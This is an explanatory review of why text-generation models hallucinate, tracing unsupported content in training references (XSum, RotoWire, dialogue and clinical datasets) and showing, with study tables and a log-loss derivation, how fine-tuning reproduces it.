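RotoWire pairs statistics from professional basketball games with reports by sports journalists. For one game, the table shows that the Houston Rockets beat the Denver Nuggets 108–96 and lists each player's points, rebounds and minutes. The report also includes details that a fan would want but that aren't in the table: Dwight Howard had missed the previous 11 games with a knee injury, Houston had won six of its last seven, and the teams would meet again on Wednesday.

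Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, estimates that only about 60% of the content of these reports can be matched to the tables. To learn what the rest consists of, Wang sorted the unmatched statements in 30 reports:

| Unmatched content | Share |
|---|---|
| History, such as recent form and career records | 43.9% |
| The teams' schedules | 21.0% |
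| Events during the game, such as a late winning shot | 14.7% |
| Judgements, such as who carried the team | 14.7% |
| Combined statistics for several players | 5.7% |

The last group shouldn't count as hallucination in the sense used here, because a reader can add up two players' points. Crude matching may also explain some of the missing 40%. With better rules and extra team totals in the tables, Wang traced 74% of the numbers in the reports to a table entry, leaving about a quarter untraced. *Map&Make* (2025), which uses RotoWire for the reverse task of turning reports into tables, also found that the reports add streaks, recent form and upcoming fixtures.

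A system trained on RotoWire generated a sentence saying that the Rockets were eight points down at half-time, "came out firing" in the third quarter and sealed "the victory on the road". It reads like a match report, but the table lists the Rockets as the home team. Wang gives the sentence as an example of multiple hallucinations.

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), an automatic test classed 59% of the reference sentences in a clinical dataset as unsupported.

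Having people write references from the data reduces divergence but doesn't eliminate it. *Sticking to the Facts* reports less divergence in WebNLG, whose references people wrote this way, than in WikiBio. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that one reference in E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, adds that the place "is reasonably priced". *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) suggests that such additions occur because tables are compact and specific while references are more general, and because annotators have to interpret the data before they can write about it. Its example is a reference that describes a video game as "fun", which a table of facts is unlikely to contain.

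### Conversations with a passage attached

Some datasets are used to train models to converse from supplied material. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one crowdworker plays a "wizard", who receives a Wikipedia passage at each turn, and another plays an "apprentice", who wants to learn about the topic. The wizard's reply is the reference. In CMU-DoG, workers discuss a film using its Wikipedia page, and some are asked to persuade their partner to watch it. In TopicalChat, workers receive facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and the news, and partners sometimes receive different facts.

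Dziri, Milton and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022) that these workers had little incentive to stay with the passage. The design encouraged them to be informative, and they sometimes ignored the passage, drew on their own knowledge or invented a persona. In one exchange, the passage is about stories in which time travellers alter the past, and the apprentice says they love such fiction. The wizard replies that the best version is in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, which is a good reply but has no support in the passage.

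Two linguists judged 200 reference replies from each of three datasets. They found unsupported content in 62.0% of the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% from CMU-DoG and 63.9% from TopicalChat. Over half of these hallucinations disclosed something about the speaker, such as an opinion, a feeling or an experience.

Counting a favourite film as a hallucination is a choice, and a stricter focus on factual claims would give lower rates. But the knowledge behind personal remarks is also the hardest to pass on to a model. A journalist's "2016" is on public record, so a model may have seen it in pretraining. A worker who mentions a childhood pet is drawing on personal experience, which no training text could give the model as its own.

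### What summarisers trained on XSum returned

Maynez and colleagues made the standard comparison between noisy references and the output of models trained on them. They drew 500 articles at random from the part of XSum that the models had not trained on. For each article, they collected the journalist's reference sentence and the summaries of four systems, 2,500 texts in all. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each text, and a text counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

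The systems represent the techniques of the time. PtGen is a recurrent network that can copy words from the article. TConvS2S is the convolutional network introduced with the XSum dataset. TranS2S is a Transformer, the design behind current language models, and starts from random parameters. BertS2S has a similar design but starts from the pretrained model BERT. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of hallucination.

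| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic, but the summary was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists (the references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

Nearly three-quarters of the references contain information that is not in the article. The four systems reproduce this pattern without amplifying it. Their rates of extrinsic hallucination are all slightly below the references' rate, and the difference is statistically significant for PtGen and BertS2S.

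Annotators checked the hallucinated system summaries and found that few were true. Nobody checked the references, which Maynez and colleagues describe as "presumably factual". That is a fair assumption about sentences that BBC journalists wrote about their own stories, but the contrast between true references and false outputs depends on it.

The often-quoted figure from this study, that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, mostly agrees with the table. For the four systems together, 17.2 of every 267.0 were in true summaries, which leaves 93.6%. The rate is 96.5% for PtGen but 89.7% for BertS2S. Maynez and colleagues also write that over 90% of BertS2S's hallucinations of both kinds were erroneous, but their numbers give 89.3%. "Erroneous" is also a little strong, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged it true, so the remainder includes any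 they disagreed about.

BertS2S's additions were the most likely to be true, which makes sense if pretraining supplied some of the background knowledge that the journalists had. Cao and colleagues' entity count for BART, which is also pretrained, is consistent with this.

Similar rates in references and outputs don't prove that one caused the other. Maynez and colleagues studied a single dataset and had no system trained on a clean version of it. Zhang and colleagues' scores help a little, because they cover two designs, Pegasus and BRIO, that developers had fine-tuned on each of two datasets:

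| Writer | Faithfulness on CNN/Daily Mail | Faithfulness on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 0.58 |

A model of the same design is far less faithful after training on the noisier references. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, attributes such differences between the two datasets mainly to divergence between references and their sources. Another possible reason is that CNN/Daily Mail summaries reuse much of the article's wording, and a system that copies has fewer chances to make errors.

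In both columns the models are more faithful than the noisy references they learned from. Dhingra and colleagues found something similar for WikiBio, where raters preferred sentences from the best of the trained systems to the references. The raters were told to penalize added information even if it was true, but they also weighed naturalness and informativeness, so their preferences don't only measure how well the source supports a sentence.

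### Why misreadings point to the model

Intrinsic hallucinations, by contrast, appeared in only 7.4% of the references but in 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries. If the systems had simply learned to misstate or recombine an article as often as journalists do, they would have done so less than half as often. The annotators also marked more intrinsic spans in each system's summaries (between 518 and 625) than in the references (276).

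Some of the references' 7.4% are probably not mistakes, and the "President Obama" case is one example. The systems' recombinations were rarely correct.

The differences between systems fit Maynez and colleagues' explanation that intrinsic hallucinations come from a poor representation of the document. PtGen, which can copy words from the article, had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination but the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination, because it combined the article's words wrongly. The pretrained BertS2S, which should represent text best, had the lowest intrinsic rate.

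The same study also checked for contradictions with an entailment classifier, but its results deserve less weight than the annotators' labels. It labelled 20.0% of the references and 20.4% of BertS2S's summaries as contradicting their articles, which would put the best system about level with the journalists. The other three systems ranged from 25.6% to 33.0%. It is hard to believe, though, that one in five BBC articles contradicts its own opening sentence. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, and Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that it was not well suited to whole articles.

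Noisy references could still contribute to misreadings indirectly, because a system gets less training in using the article accurately if much of what it must predict isn't there. Comparing error rates can't rule this out, though it shows that the systems were not copying the journalists' rate of error.

### Amplification in dialogue models

Dziri and colleagues asked whether models add even more unsupported content than their references do. They fine-tuned three models on each of the dialogue datasets. GPT-2 received the passage and the conversation as one text. DoHA, built on BART, processes the two separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with control tokens, extra input symbols that steer it towards objective statements supported by the passage. The two linguists who had judged the references then judged 200 replies from each model on each dataset. The table shows the percentage of these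 replies with unsupported content.

| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (the references) | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 amplified the hallucination in the references on all three datasets, and the total share of hallucinated replies understates the change. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% of the workers' replies had no support in the passage, and another 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content. For GPT-2, the figures were 66.0% and 15.2%. The workers usually gave some information from the passage and added a remark of their own, whereas GPT-2 mostly ignored the passage. When it was given a definition of cinematography and asked what it thought of the subject, it replied that it was studying it and had been doing photography for over 15 years.

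The evidence about DoHA is weaker. With 200 replies on each side, chance can produce gaps of up to about nine points, and DoHA exceeds the references by more than that only on TopicalChat. The 62.0% baseline for Wizard of Wikipedia is also uncertain, because less specialised annotators who judged 4,000 of its references found unsupported content in 74.4%. DoHA's 68.5% is below that figure and GPT-2's 81.2% is only about seven points above it, although different annotators may have applied the categories differently. The comparison also uses references from the training portion of each dataset but model replies from the test portion.

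CTRL did much better than the references on Wizard of Wikipedia and about the same on the other two datasets. However, the linguists classed 42.0% of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies as "uncooperative", meaning that the passage supported them but they did not fit the conversation. Most of these replies copied large parts of the passage. When asked about cinematography, CTRL replied with the whole definition, including the light-sensitive film stock, and then asked "What about you?"

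The XSum systems added information missing from the source about as often as their references did, or somewhat less often, while at least one dialogue model did so much more often than its references. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. For example, Maynez and colleagues' systems used beam search while Dziri and colleagues' used sampling, and a chat gives a model more chances to make an unsupported remark than a one-sentence summary does. Dziri and colleagues list possible causes in training and decoding but did not test them.

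### Prompting in place of fine-tuning

From about 2022, large models could summarise an article when asked. Developers had fine-tuned these models on instructions for many tasks but, as far as outsiders knew, not on XSum or CNN/Daily Mail. If noisy references had caused the additions, these models should make fewer of them.

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems on 200 fresh articles, half from CNN and half from the BBC. The first was an instruction-tuned GPT-3 that received only the article and a request for a summary of a given length. The second was BRIO, fine-tuned on the matching dataset. The third, T0, was trained on many tasks, including XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. For each article, three people picked the best and worst summaries.

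A majority of annotators liked GPT-3's summary best for 57% of the BBC articles and least for 15%. For BRIO the figures were 20% and 56%, and annotators who disliked its summaries often cited misleading or incorrect information. T0 came in between, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that its training on other tasks offset some of the noise from XSum.

BRIO also did poorly on complete articles because the XSum articles it was trained on lacked their opening sentence. For around 30% of the BBC articles, its output was useless, for instance "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers first looked for a better summary among its other candidate outputs. If they found none, they removed the article's first sentence to match the training data, and BRIO then often produced a proper summary with false statements in it.

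Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness separately from these judgements of overall preference. On XSum, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 called Instruct Davinci scored 0.97, while the fine-tuned Pegasus and BRIO scored 0.57 and 0.58. This gap alone doesn't show that the references were to blame, since Instruct Davinci was also a much larger model with different pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on the same task with and without five article–reference pairs from the dataset in the prompt. The models' parameters were the same in both conditions.

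| Model | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples | CNN/Daily Mail, no examples | CNN/Daily Mail, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Instruct Ada | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, no instruction tuning) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Five XSum references, given as examples, made Instruct Davinci unfaithful in about a fifth more of its summaries, while five from CNN/Daily Mail made almost no difference. The XSum examples also improved its style, raising coherence from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5. The model evidently learned from the references to write like a BBC introduction and to go beyond the article. Each dataset was tested with only one small set of examples, all with short articles, so the size of the drop in faithfulness may not be typical. But the result is better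 evidence about the influence of references than any comparison between different models.

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) find the same effect with fine-tuning in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, and separate additions from contradictions. They had the model Llama-3.1-8B use accounts of patients' hospital stays to write discharge instructions. Clinicians marked the hallucinations without knowing which system had written each text. They found 29 when the model was only prompted, and 57 after it was fine-tuned on instructions that other clinicians had written.

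The whole increase was in unsupported content, which rose from 21 items to 50. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. Contradicted facts went from 8 to 7. Fine-tuning on human references thus more than doubled the extrinsic hallucinations and barely changed the intrinsic ones, as one would expect if the model learns from the references to add unsupported content but not to misread the source. The counts are small, but they fit both the XSum comparison and the prompting test. The clinicians also rated the fine-tuned model's text as more fluent and coherent, so its readers would have had less warning that anything was wrong.

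Prompted models still hallucinate. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), an author checked 120 generated plain-language summaries of research paper sections and found hallucinated content in 22. Some added correct information from elsewhere, some added incorrect information, and some reversed the direction of a finding. On Seethakantha and colleagues' hospital task, prompted GPT-5 produced 36 hallucinations, more than the far smaller Llama model, though the clinicians found GPT-5's instructions more relevant.

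But the mix of errors seems to have changed. For the hallucination benchmark *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to summarise 1,278 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Of about 100 hallucinated statements they examined, only 17 were extrinsic, and one small model produced 11 of those. Among the systems trained on XSum, extrinsic hallucinations had been more than three times as common as intrinsic ones. The different articles must explain part of the contrast, but one would expect a shift in this direction once the noisy references are gone.

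### When a model writes the references

Having a model write the references removes one cause of divergence. A model that summarises an article for a training set has no interview notes to draw on, and its summary is not a sentence removed from the article, as XSum's references are. On the hundred XSum articles, Instruct Davinci's summaries scored 0.97 and the journalists' scored 0.37, which suggests that replacing the references with the model's summaries would have made the training data much cleaner, at least by this measure. Goyal and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a fine-tuned system might beat a prompted one if somebody collected enough good summaries, but that more references scraped from the web were unlikely to help.

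References written by models can still contain unsupported content, because prompted models hallucinate. If a developer had used GPT-5's hospital instructions as references, the 36 hallucinations in them would have counted as correct. A large model can also add a true fact that a smaller model hasn't learned, just as a journalist can by adding "2016".

If Ravichander and colleagues' sample is typical, a larger share of the errors than in XSum would probably be misstatements of the source, so the references themselves would teach intrinsic hallucination. Additions in the references would probably also be false more often than in XSum, because a model wrote them without a reporter's knowledge.

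Filtering the references automatically is hard. Bao and colleagues tested hallucination detectors on their collection of difficult summaries, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors should do better on ordinary summaries, but a filter would leave the subtle cases in the training set. None of these studies audits a model-written training set from 2025 or 2026 as Dhingra and colleagues audited WikiBio, and the rates for prompted models are only an indirect guide to how noisy such sets are.

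## Why training on log loss reproduces unsupported content

Models fine-tuned on noisy references often add unsupported content about as frequently as the references do. Log loss gives a reason to expect this, because it is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the references, whatever the references contain. Log loss is still the usual training objective. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes standard fine-tuning as minimising it token by token, with a target that gives probability 1 to the reference's token and 0 to every other.

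### The model with the lowest log loss

For one training pair, the log loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the reference *y* given the source *x*. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.

To find the best possible model, imagine that many people each wrote a reference for the same source, and let r(y | x) be the share of them who wrote *y*. Real datasets usually have only one reference per source, so a model has to estimate these shares from the references for similar sources. The average loss for source *x* is

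L = −Σ r(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It splits into two parts:

L = H(r) + KL(r ‖ p)

H(r) = −Σ r(y | x) log r(y | x)

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y | x) log [r(y | x) / p(y | x)]

The first part, the entropy, measures how much the references for one source vary. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities p are from the references' shares r. It is never negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1, −KL is at most Σ r × (p/r − 1) = Σ p − Σ r, which is at most 0 because the shares sum to 1 and the probabilities sum to at most 1. KL is zero only when p and r are equal.

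The model with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the references' distribution exactly. If 30% of the references for a certain kind of article include a name that the article omits, this model also includes such a name 30% of the time. The probabilities in these formulas depend on the source *x*, but no term measures whether *x* supports *y*.

Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about pretraining. If a model gives some group of texts too little probability overall, scaling that probability up would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Models trained this way therefore tend to be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. They add that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, so training moves a model towards a perfect copy rather than producing one. Later reinforcement learning can move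 the model away from that copy. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The argument therefore applies most directly to models whose last stage of training was fine-tuning on references.

### A weekday that the source does not give

To see what a perfect copy does, consider an invented example in which 60% of a news agency's headlines end in "on" and a day of the week, with all seven days equally common. The articles never indicate the day, but the journalists knew it, so every headline is true.

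At the end of a headline, the best possible model gives "on" a probability of 0.6 and the end-of-text marker 0.4. After "on", it gives each day of the week a probability of 1/7, because nothing in the article makes one day more likely than another. The table shows the results for this agency and for a second one that names the day in 35% of its headlines, assuming that the rest of each headline is correct.

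| Decoding method | Outputs with a day, 60% agency | False outputs | Outputs with a day, 35% agency | False outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60% | 51% | 35% | 30% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Likeliest whole sequence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When sampled, the model adds a day of the week as often as the journalists did, in 60% of outputs. The day is wrong six times in seven, so about 51% of all outputs (0.6 × 6/7) are false, even though every reference was true.

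With greedy decoding, the model always adds a day for the first agency, because "on" is more probable than stopping. Whichever day it names will be wrong for 86% of the articles. For the second agency, stopping is more probable, so the model never adds a day.

A search for the most likely complete headline omits the day in both cases. For the first agency, the headline without a day has a probability of 0.4. Headlines with a day have a total probability of 0.6, but this is divided among seven versions, so each gets less than 0.09. A version with a day would be the most likely headline only if more than seven-eighths of the references included a day.

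The example makes this kind of search look safer than it is. The XSum summarisers that Maynez and colleagues tested used beam search, and they still added unsupported content to most of their summaries. A weekday at the end of a headline is easy to leave off, but an unsupported first name or job title is usually in the middle of a sentence. A faithful summary can also be worded in many ways, so its probability is split among those wordings too. In practice, beam search often includes a correction that favours longer outputs.

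The model produces false weekdays even when training succeeds. With natural logarithms, the perfect copy has an average loss of 1.84 on the choice of ending. A more cautious model that added a day only 1% of the time would have a loss of 3.93, and one that never added a day would have an infinite loss. Someone who knew the day, but not whether the journalist would mention it, could reduce the loss to 0.67. The other 1.17 of the perfect copy's loss comes from not knowing the day, and more training on the same kind of pairs won't reduce it.

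A journalist wrote "Thursday" because the event happened on Thursday, but nothing else in the training pair indicates the day. The model therefore learns to add such details without learning the facts that made them true.

*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) describes a close parallel in medicine. The sources were abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on a treatment, and the references were plain-language versions written by experts. Some references stated that the evidence "is current to" a date that the abstract did not give. After fine-tuning, models reproduced the phrase with incorrect dates. An invented date is worse than no date because a reader who wants to know how recent the evidence is could mistake it for the real one.

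The same thing can happen with names. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) gives an example from an article about the mountain biker Rachel Atherton. The printed excerpt uses only her surname, but the model's summary calls her "Laura Atherton". XSum references usually introduce people by their full names, and the model filled in a plausible first name.

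A model can predict a missing fact better than chance if it learned that fact in pretraining. Supplying the right year or first name lowers the loss, so training on noisy references also teaches the model to use stored knowledge when the source omits a fact. But stored knowledge can't supply a date that the writer took from an internal file, or the weekday of an event after pretraining ended.

### How far a few bad references can move a model

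Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argue in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that log loss gives noisy references more influence on a model than their number alone would, because the loss has no upper limit. A reference to which the model assigns a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6 to the loss, one with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8, and a single reference with a probability of zero makes the total infinite. A model therefore can't ignore a small group of strange references, however well it predicts the others.

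They compare KL divergence with another measure of the difference between two distributions, the total variation distance:

TV(r, p) = ½ Σ |r(y | x) − p(y | x)|

Total variation distance (TV) is never greater than 1. Suppose a judge must decide whether a text came from a person or from the model, when both are equally likely. The best possible judge is right with probability ½ + TV/2, which ranges from chance at a distance of 0 to certainty at a distance of 1. If a model assigns zero probability to 2% of the references and matches the rest perfectly, its total variation distance is only 0.02, but its KL divergence is infinite.

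Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to data with a large group of points around zero and a smaller group far to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss covers both groups, and its peak lies between them, at about 3, where there is hardly any data. The curve with the lowest total variation covers only the large group. Choosing the most likely output from the first curve doesn't fix the problem, because that output almost never occurs in the data.

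They then looked for such outliers in Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news articles with their headlines. They read 300 headlines and judged whether each one followed from its text or required new facts. In their example, the text says that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds "Thursday". They point out that a model that gives this word a high probability must also invent dates for other articles.

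| | Requires new facts | Follows from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of headlines | 35% | 65% |
| Average log loss | 34.3 | 20.5 |

Headlines that required new facts made up 35% of the sample but about 47% of the total loss. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required new facts. Kang and Hashimoto conclude that much of a model's learning has to go toward hallucinating if it is to reach a low loss on this dataset, and they propose leaving out high-loss references during training.

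The count shows that unsupported headlines are harder to predict, as one would expect if the article doesn't contain the information they add. It doesn't measure how much those headlines changed the model during training. Some of the gap may also be due to length, since a headline's loss is summed over its tokens and an added fact takes extra words.

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, explain the influence of outliers through the size of the training step. For one training pair, the gradients (the directions in which the parameters would increase each measure) are approximately:

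- for KL: −(1/p) × ∇p
- for TV: −(1/r) × ∇p if p is below r, and 0 otherwise

Here ∇p is the direction that raises the reference's probability. Log loss multiplies it by 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, and Ji, Ke and colleagues conclude that a reference with very low probability under the model causes a very large step towards it. The factor is smaller under total variation, and it is zero when the model already assigns the text too much probability.

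Log loss gives improbable tokens far more weight than a bounded loss does, but not unlimited weight, because the gradient of a token's probability, ∇p, shrinks as p does. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) works out the net effect for a single token by measuring the push on the score that the network converts into the token's probability. Under log loss the push is 1 − p, which can't exceed 1. Under a bounded loss of 1 − p, which is the total variation distance when the reference's token is the only target, the push is p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99 under log loss and 0.0099 under the bounded loss, a hundredfold difference. At a probability of 0.9 the two are nearly the same, 0.10 and 0.09.

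The weight that log loss gives improbable tokens can help or harm, depending on what the model already knows. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, which is common in pretraining data, its average score on five tests was 6.5 with log loss and 10.6 with the bounded loss. On medical reasoning, the two losses did about equally well. On text-art puzzles that pretraining had not covered, log loss did better because the model had to learn from tokens it found improbable. None of these tasks measures faithfulness to a source, but the results show that an improbable token can be either noise or what the model most needs to learn.

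The case against log loss has a more basic limit. A language model, unlike a bell curve with its single peak, can represent a mixture such as "60% with a day, 40% without". The model with the lowest total variation distance from the references is therefore also a perfect copy of them, including their false weekdays. Minimizing the distance token by token can be worse, because the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common token. The model would then drop a habit found in 35% of references but always reproduce one found in 60%. Bounded losses limit the influence of unusual references. Headlines with new facts are a minority in Gigaword, but about three-quarters of XSum's references contain unsupported content, so the faithful references are the unusual ones there.

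Flores and Cohan also tested, on five datasets, the assumption that noisy references have a higher loss. They counted a reference as noisy if it contained a name, date, number or (in the medical sets) condition that the source did not. Before fine-tuning, noisy and clean references had about the same loss. After one pass through the data, the noisy ones had a higher loss in all five, but often only slightly. The noisy references had a loss of 0.65 against 0.44 for the clean ones in Cochrane, and 0.049 against 0.043 in XSum.

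The differences were larger for the names, dates and numbers themselves. In noisy Cochrane references, unsupported items had an average loss of 1.59 and supported ones 0.33. In XSum, unsupported items had the lower loss, at 0.95 compared with 1.35 for supported ones. This may be because Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART that had already been fine-tuned on XSum. Once a model has learned a dataset's patterns, the dataset's unsupported details are less surprising. In the weekday example, this is true of the word "on" but not of the day. After training, the loss is 0.51 for "on" and 0.92 for stopping, so starting the unsupported detail is less surprising than leaving it out. The day itself adds another 1.95, which makes the headline harder to predict with the day than without it.

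### When in fine-tuning the habit appears

If models learn to add unsupported details from their references, the additions should become more common as fine-tuning goes on. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved copies of BART and PEGASUS at ten stages of fine-tuning on each of three datasets: XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum (interviews with summaries). At every stage, they had the models summarise 800 unseen sources and used a classifier to estimate how many summary sentences contained factual errors. They expected the models to make the most errors early on and fewer as training continued.

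On XSum, errors increased gradually during training. The models began by copying long stretches of the article, a tendency left over from pretraining. BART copied as little as the references do after about 10% of its training, and PEGASUS after about 30%. After that, the style hardly changed, but the summaries' wording kept getting closer to that of the references, and errors kept increasing. In this later period, the models also learned the references' unsupported content.

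The probabilities of individual words show the same order. One article reports that army experts examined a suspect package at an office used by the politician Naomi Long. BART soon gave a high probability to "package", which is in the article. It learned the unsupported word "Party" later and gave it a lower probability. Goyal, Xu and colleagues report that hallucinated words in references generally had lower probabilities than factual ones throughout training.

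It makes sense under log loss that a model learns to copy from the article before it learns to add unsupported details. Copying reduces the loss on many tokens at once, and a pretrained model can already do it. The article doesn't help the model predict an unsupported detail, so the model can only learn from many training pairs which kinds of detail tend to occur and where. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar delay for chatbots, which learn fine-tuning examples with new facts more slowly than examples that agree with what they have already learned.

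The model is uncertain about whether to start an unsupported detail and which one to choose, but once it has begun a familiar phrase, the rest can be easy to predict. In another XSum pair, the reference says that "flanker Jack Lam" has signed a "two-year contract" with the "Championship club until 2018". The article gives only his surname and doesn't call him a flanker. Halfway through training, "Jack", "Championship", "2018" and "flank" were still among the tokens with the highest loss, but the ending "er" was not. Loss was also high on "two" but low on "year".

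On the other two datasets, the models kept copying more than their references did. Goyal, Xu and colleagues found that freer wording became more probable during training, but copied wording remained more probable still, so a search for probable text kept choosing it. As with the 35% agency, the model has learned the less common wording but rarely produces it. The same effect may help explain why models fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail are more faithful than its references, most of which are themselves faithful.

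*FactPEGASUS* (2022) makes a stronger claim about fine-tuning, that a model imitates the hallucinations in its new dataset and can completely forget the factual behaviour it learned in pretraining. The rise in errors on XSum is consistent with imitation. Forgetting is harder to establish, because a model that copies most of an article will look factual even if it never learned to be accurate.

### What noisy references leave unexplained

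A model that imitated the references perfectly would make each kind of error as often as it appears in them. Some kinds of error appear in the model's output at a different rate, so they need a cause in the model or in decoding.

Intrinsic hallucinations, in which a summary misreads its source, were more than twice as common in the XSum systems' output as in the journalists' references, so training had not brought the KL divergence to zero. In their survey, Ji and colleagues mention two ways such misreadings can arise. The part of the network that reads the source can learn false connections between parts of the text, and the part that writes can draw on the wrong passage and confuse two similar people or things.

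In an example from Xu and Durrett, an article says that the next Olympics will be the last for Valegro, the horse of the dressage champion Charlotte Dujardin, but BART's summary says that Dujardin is retiring. The model used the article but got this fact wrong, an error that no journalist's background knowledge could have led to.

To measure how much BART uses the article in general, they compared its predictions with those of the original pretrained BART and the version fine-tuned on XSum, neither of which received the article. All three models received the summary written so far.

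| Which models without the article predicted much the same? | Share of tokens in XSum summaries |
|---|---|
| Neither | 69.6% |
| Both | 17.6% |
| Only the pretrained model | 2.5% |
| Only the fine-tuned model | 2.1% |

The remaining tokens fell between these groups. Many of the tokens that both models predicted were words such as "of" and "the", but some were names, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq". The 2.1% are the clearest examples of patterns specific to XSum. For instance, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time in XSum's training summaries and 3% of the time in CNN/Daily Mail's, because 0.5% of all XSum summaries begin by mentioning a BBC series of "letters from African journalists".

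The 2.1% figure doesn't measure the share of hallucination that comes from the references. An article about a mayoral election makes a summary more likely to include the year of the election, so the year depends on the article even if the article doesn't support it. A model can also rely heavily on the article and still misstate it, as the Dujardin summary shows.

Translation systems sometimes produce fluent sentences unrelated to the input, although the two halves of a translation pair are supposed to have the same content. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical texts. On new medical texts, 1–2% of the translations were hallucinations of this kind, compared with 33–35% on legal texts, computer manuals, film subtitles and the Koran. One system translated a line from the Koran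 about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines".

Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias contributes to hallucination. During training, the model always predicts the next word from the reference's own words, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it predicts from its own output, including its mistakes, and it has not been trained to recover from them. Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that a translation system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. For unfamiliar kinds of text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After a bad start, therefore, little in these probabilities would steer the system back to the source.

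They then continued the training with an objective that scores whole translations written by the model itself, which avoids exposure bias. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. That supports exposure bias as a partial cause, but about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. The new objective also differs from log loss in other ways, so avoiding exposure bias may not explain the whole reduction. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) suggests a simpler method, which is to replace some of the reference's words with random ones during training so that the model gets used to imperfect beginnings.

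A wider search increased hallucinations from 27–28% with greedy choice to 37–39% with a beam of 50. In the weekday example, a full search removed the unsupported detail, but there the model's probabilities exactly matched the references' frequencies. On unfamiliar text the probabilities are wrong, and a more thorough search finds more of the sentences whose probability is too high.

It is unclear how much of this applies to summarisation. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, call the connection to exposure bias tentative and point out that the evidence comes from translation. Exposure bias should also matter less for a one-sentence summary than for a long text, because fewer earlier words can be wrong. The translation results do show that models can hallucinate even when the content of their training pairs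 matches. Ji and colleagues' survey cites similar evidence from table-to-text generation, where hallucination persisted with very little divergence in the data.

Noisy references can teach a model that a name or date belongs in a certain position, but they often don't determine which one it writes. That detail can come from pretraining. Ji and colleagues report that large pretrained models can favour stored knowledge over the source. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) tested summarisers on articles newer than their pretraining data and found that pretraining made the summaries more faithful overall but also led models to insert outdated information. Fine-tuning on XSum contributed to this problem by teaching false correlations, because many of its references contain names that the article lacks.

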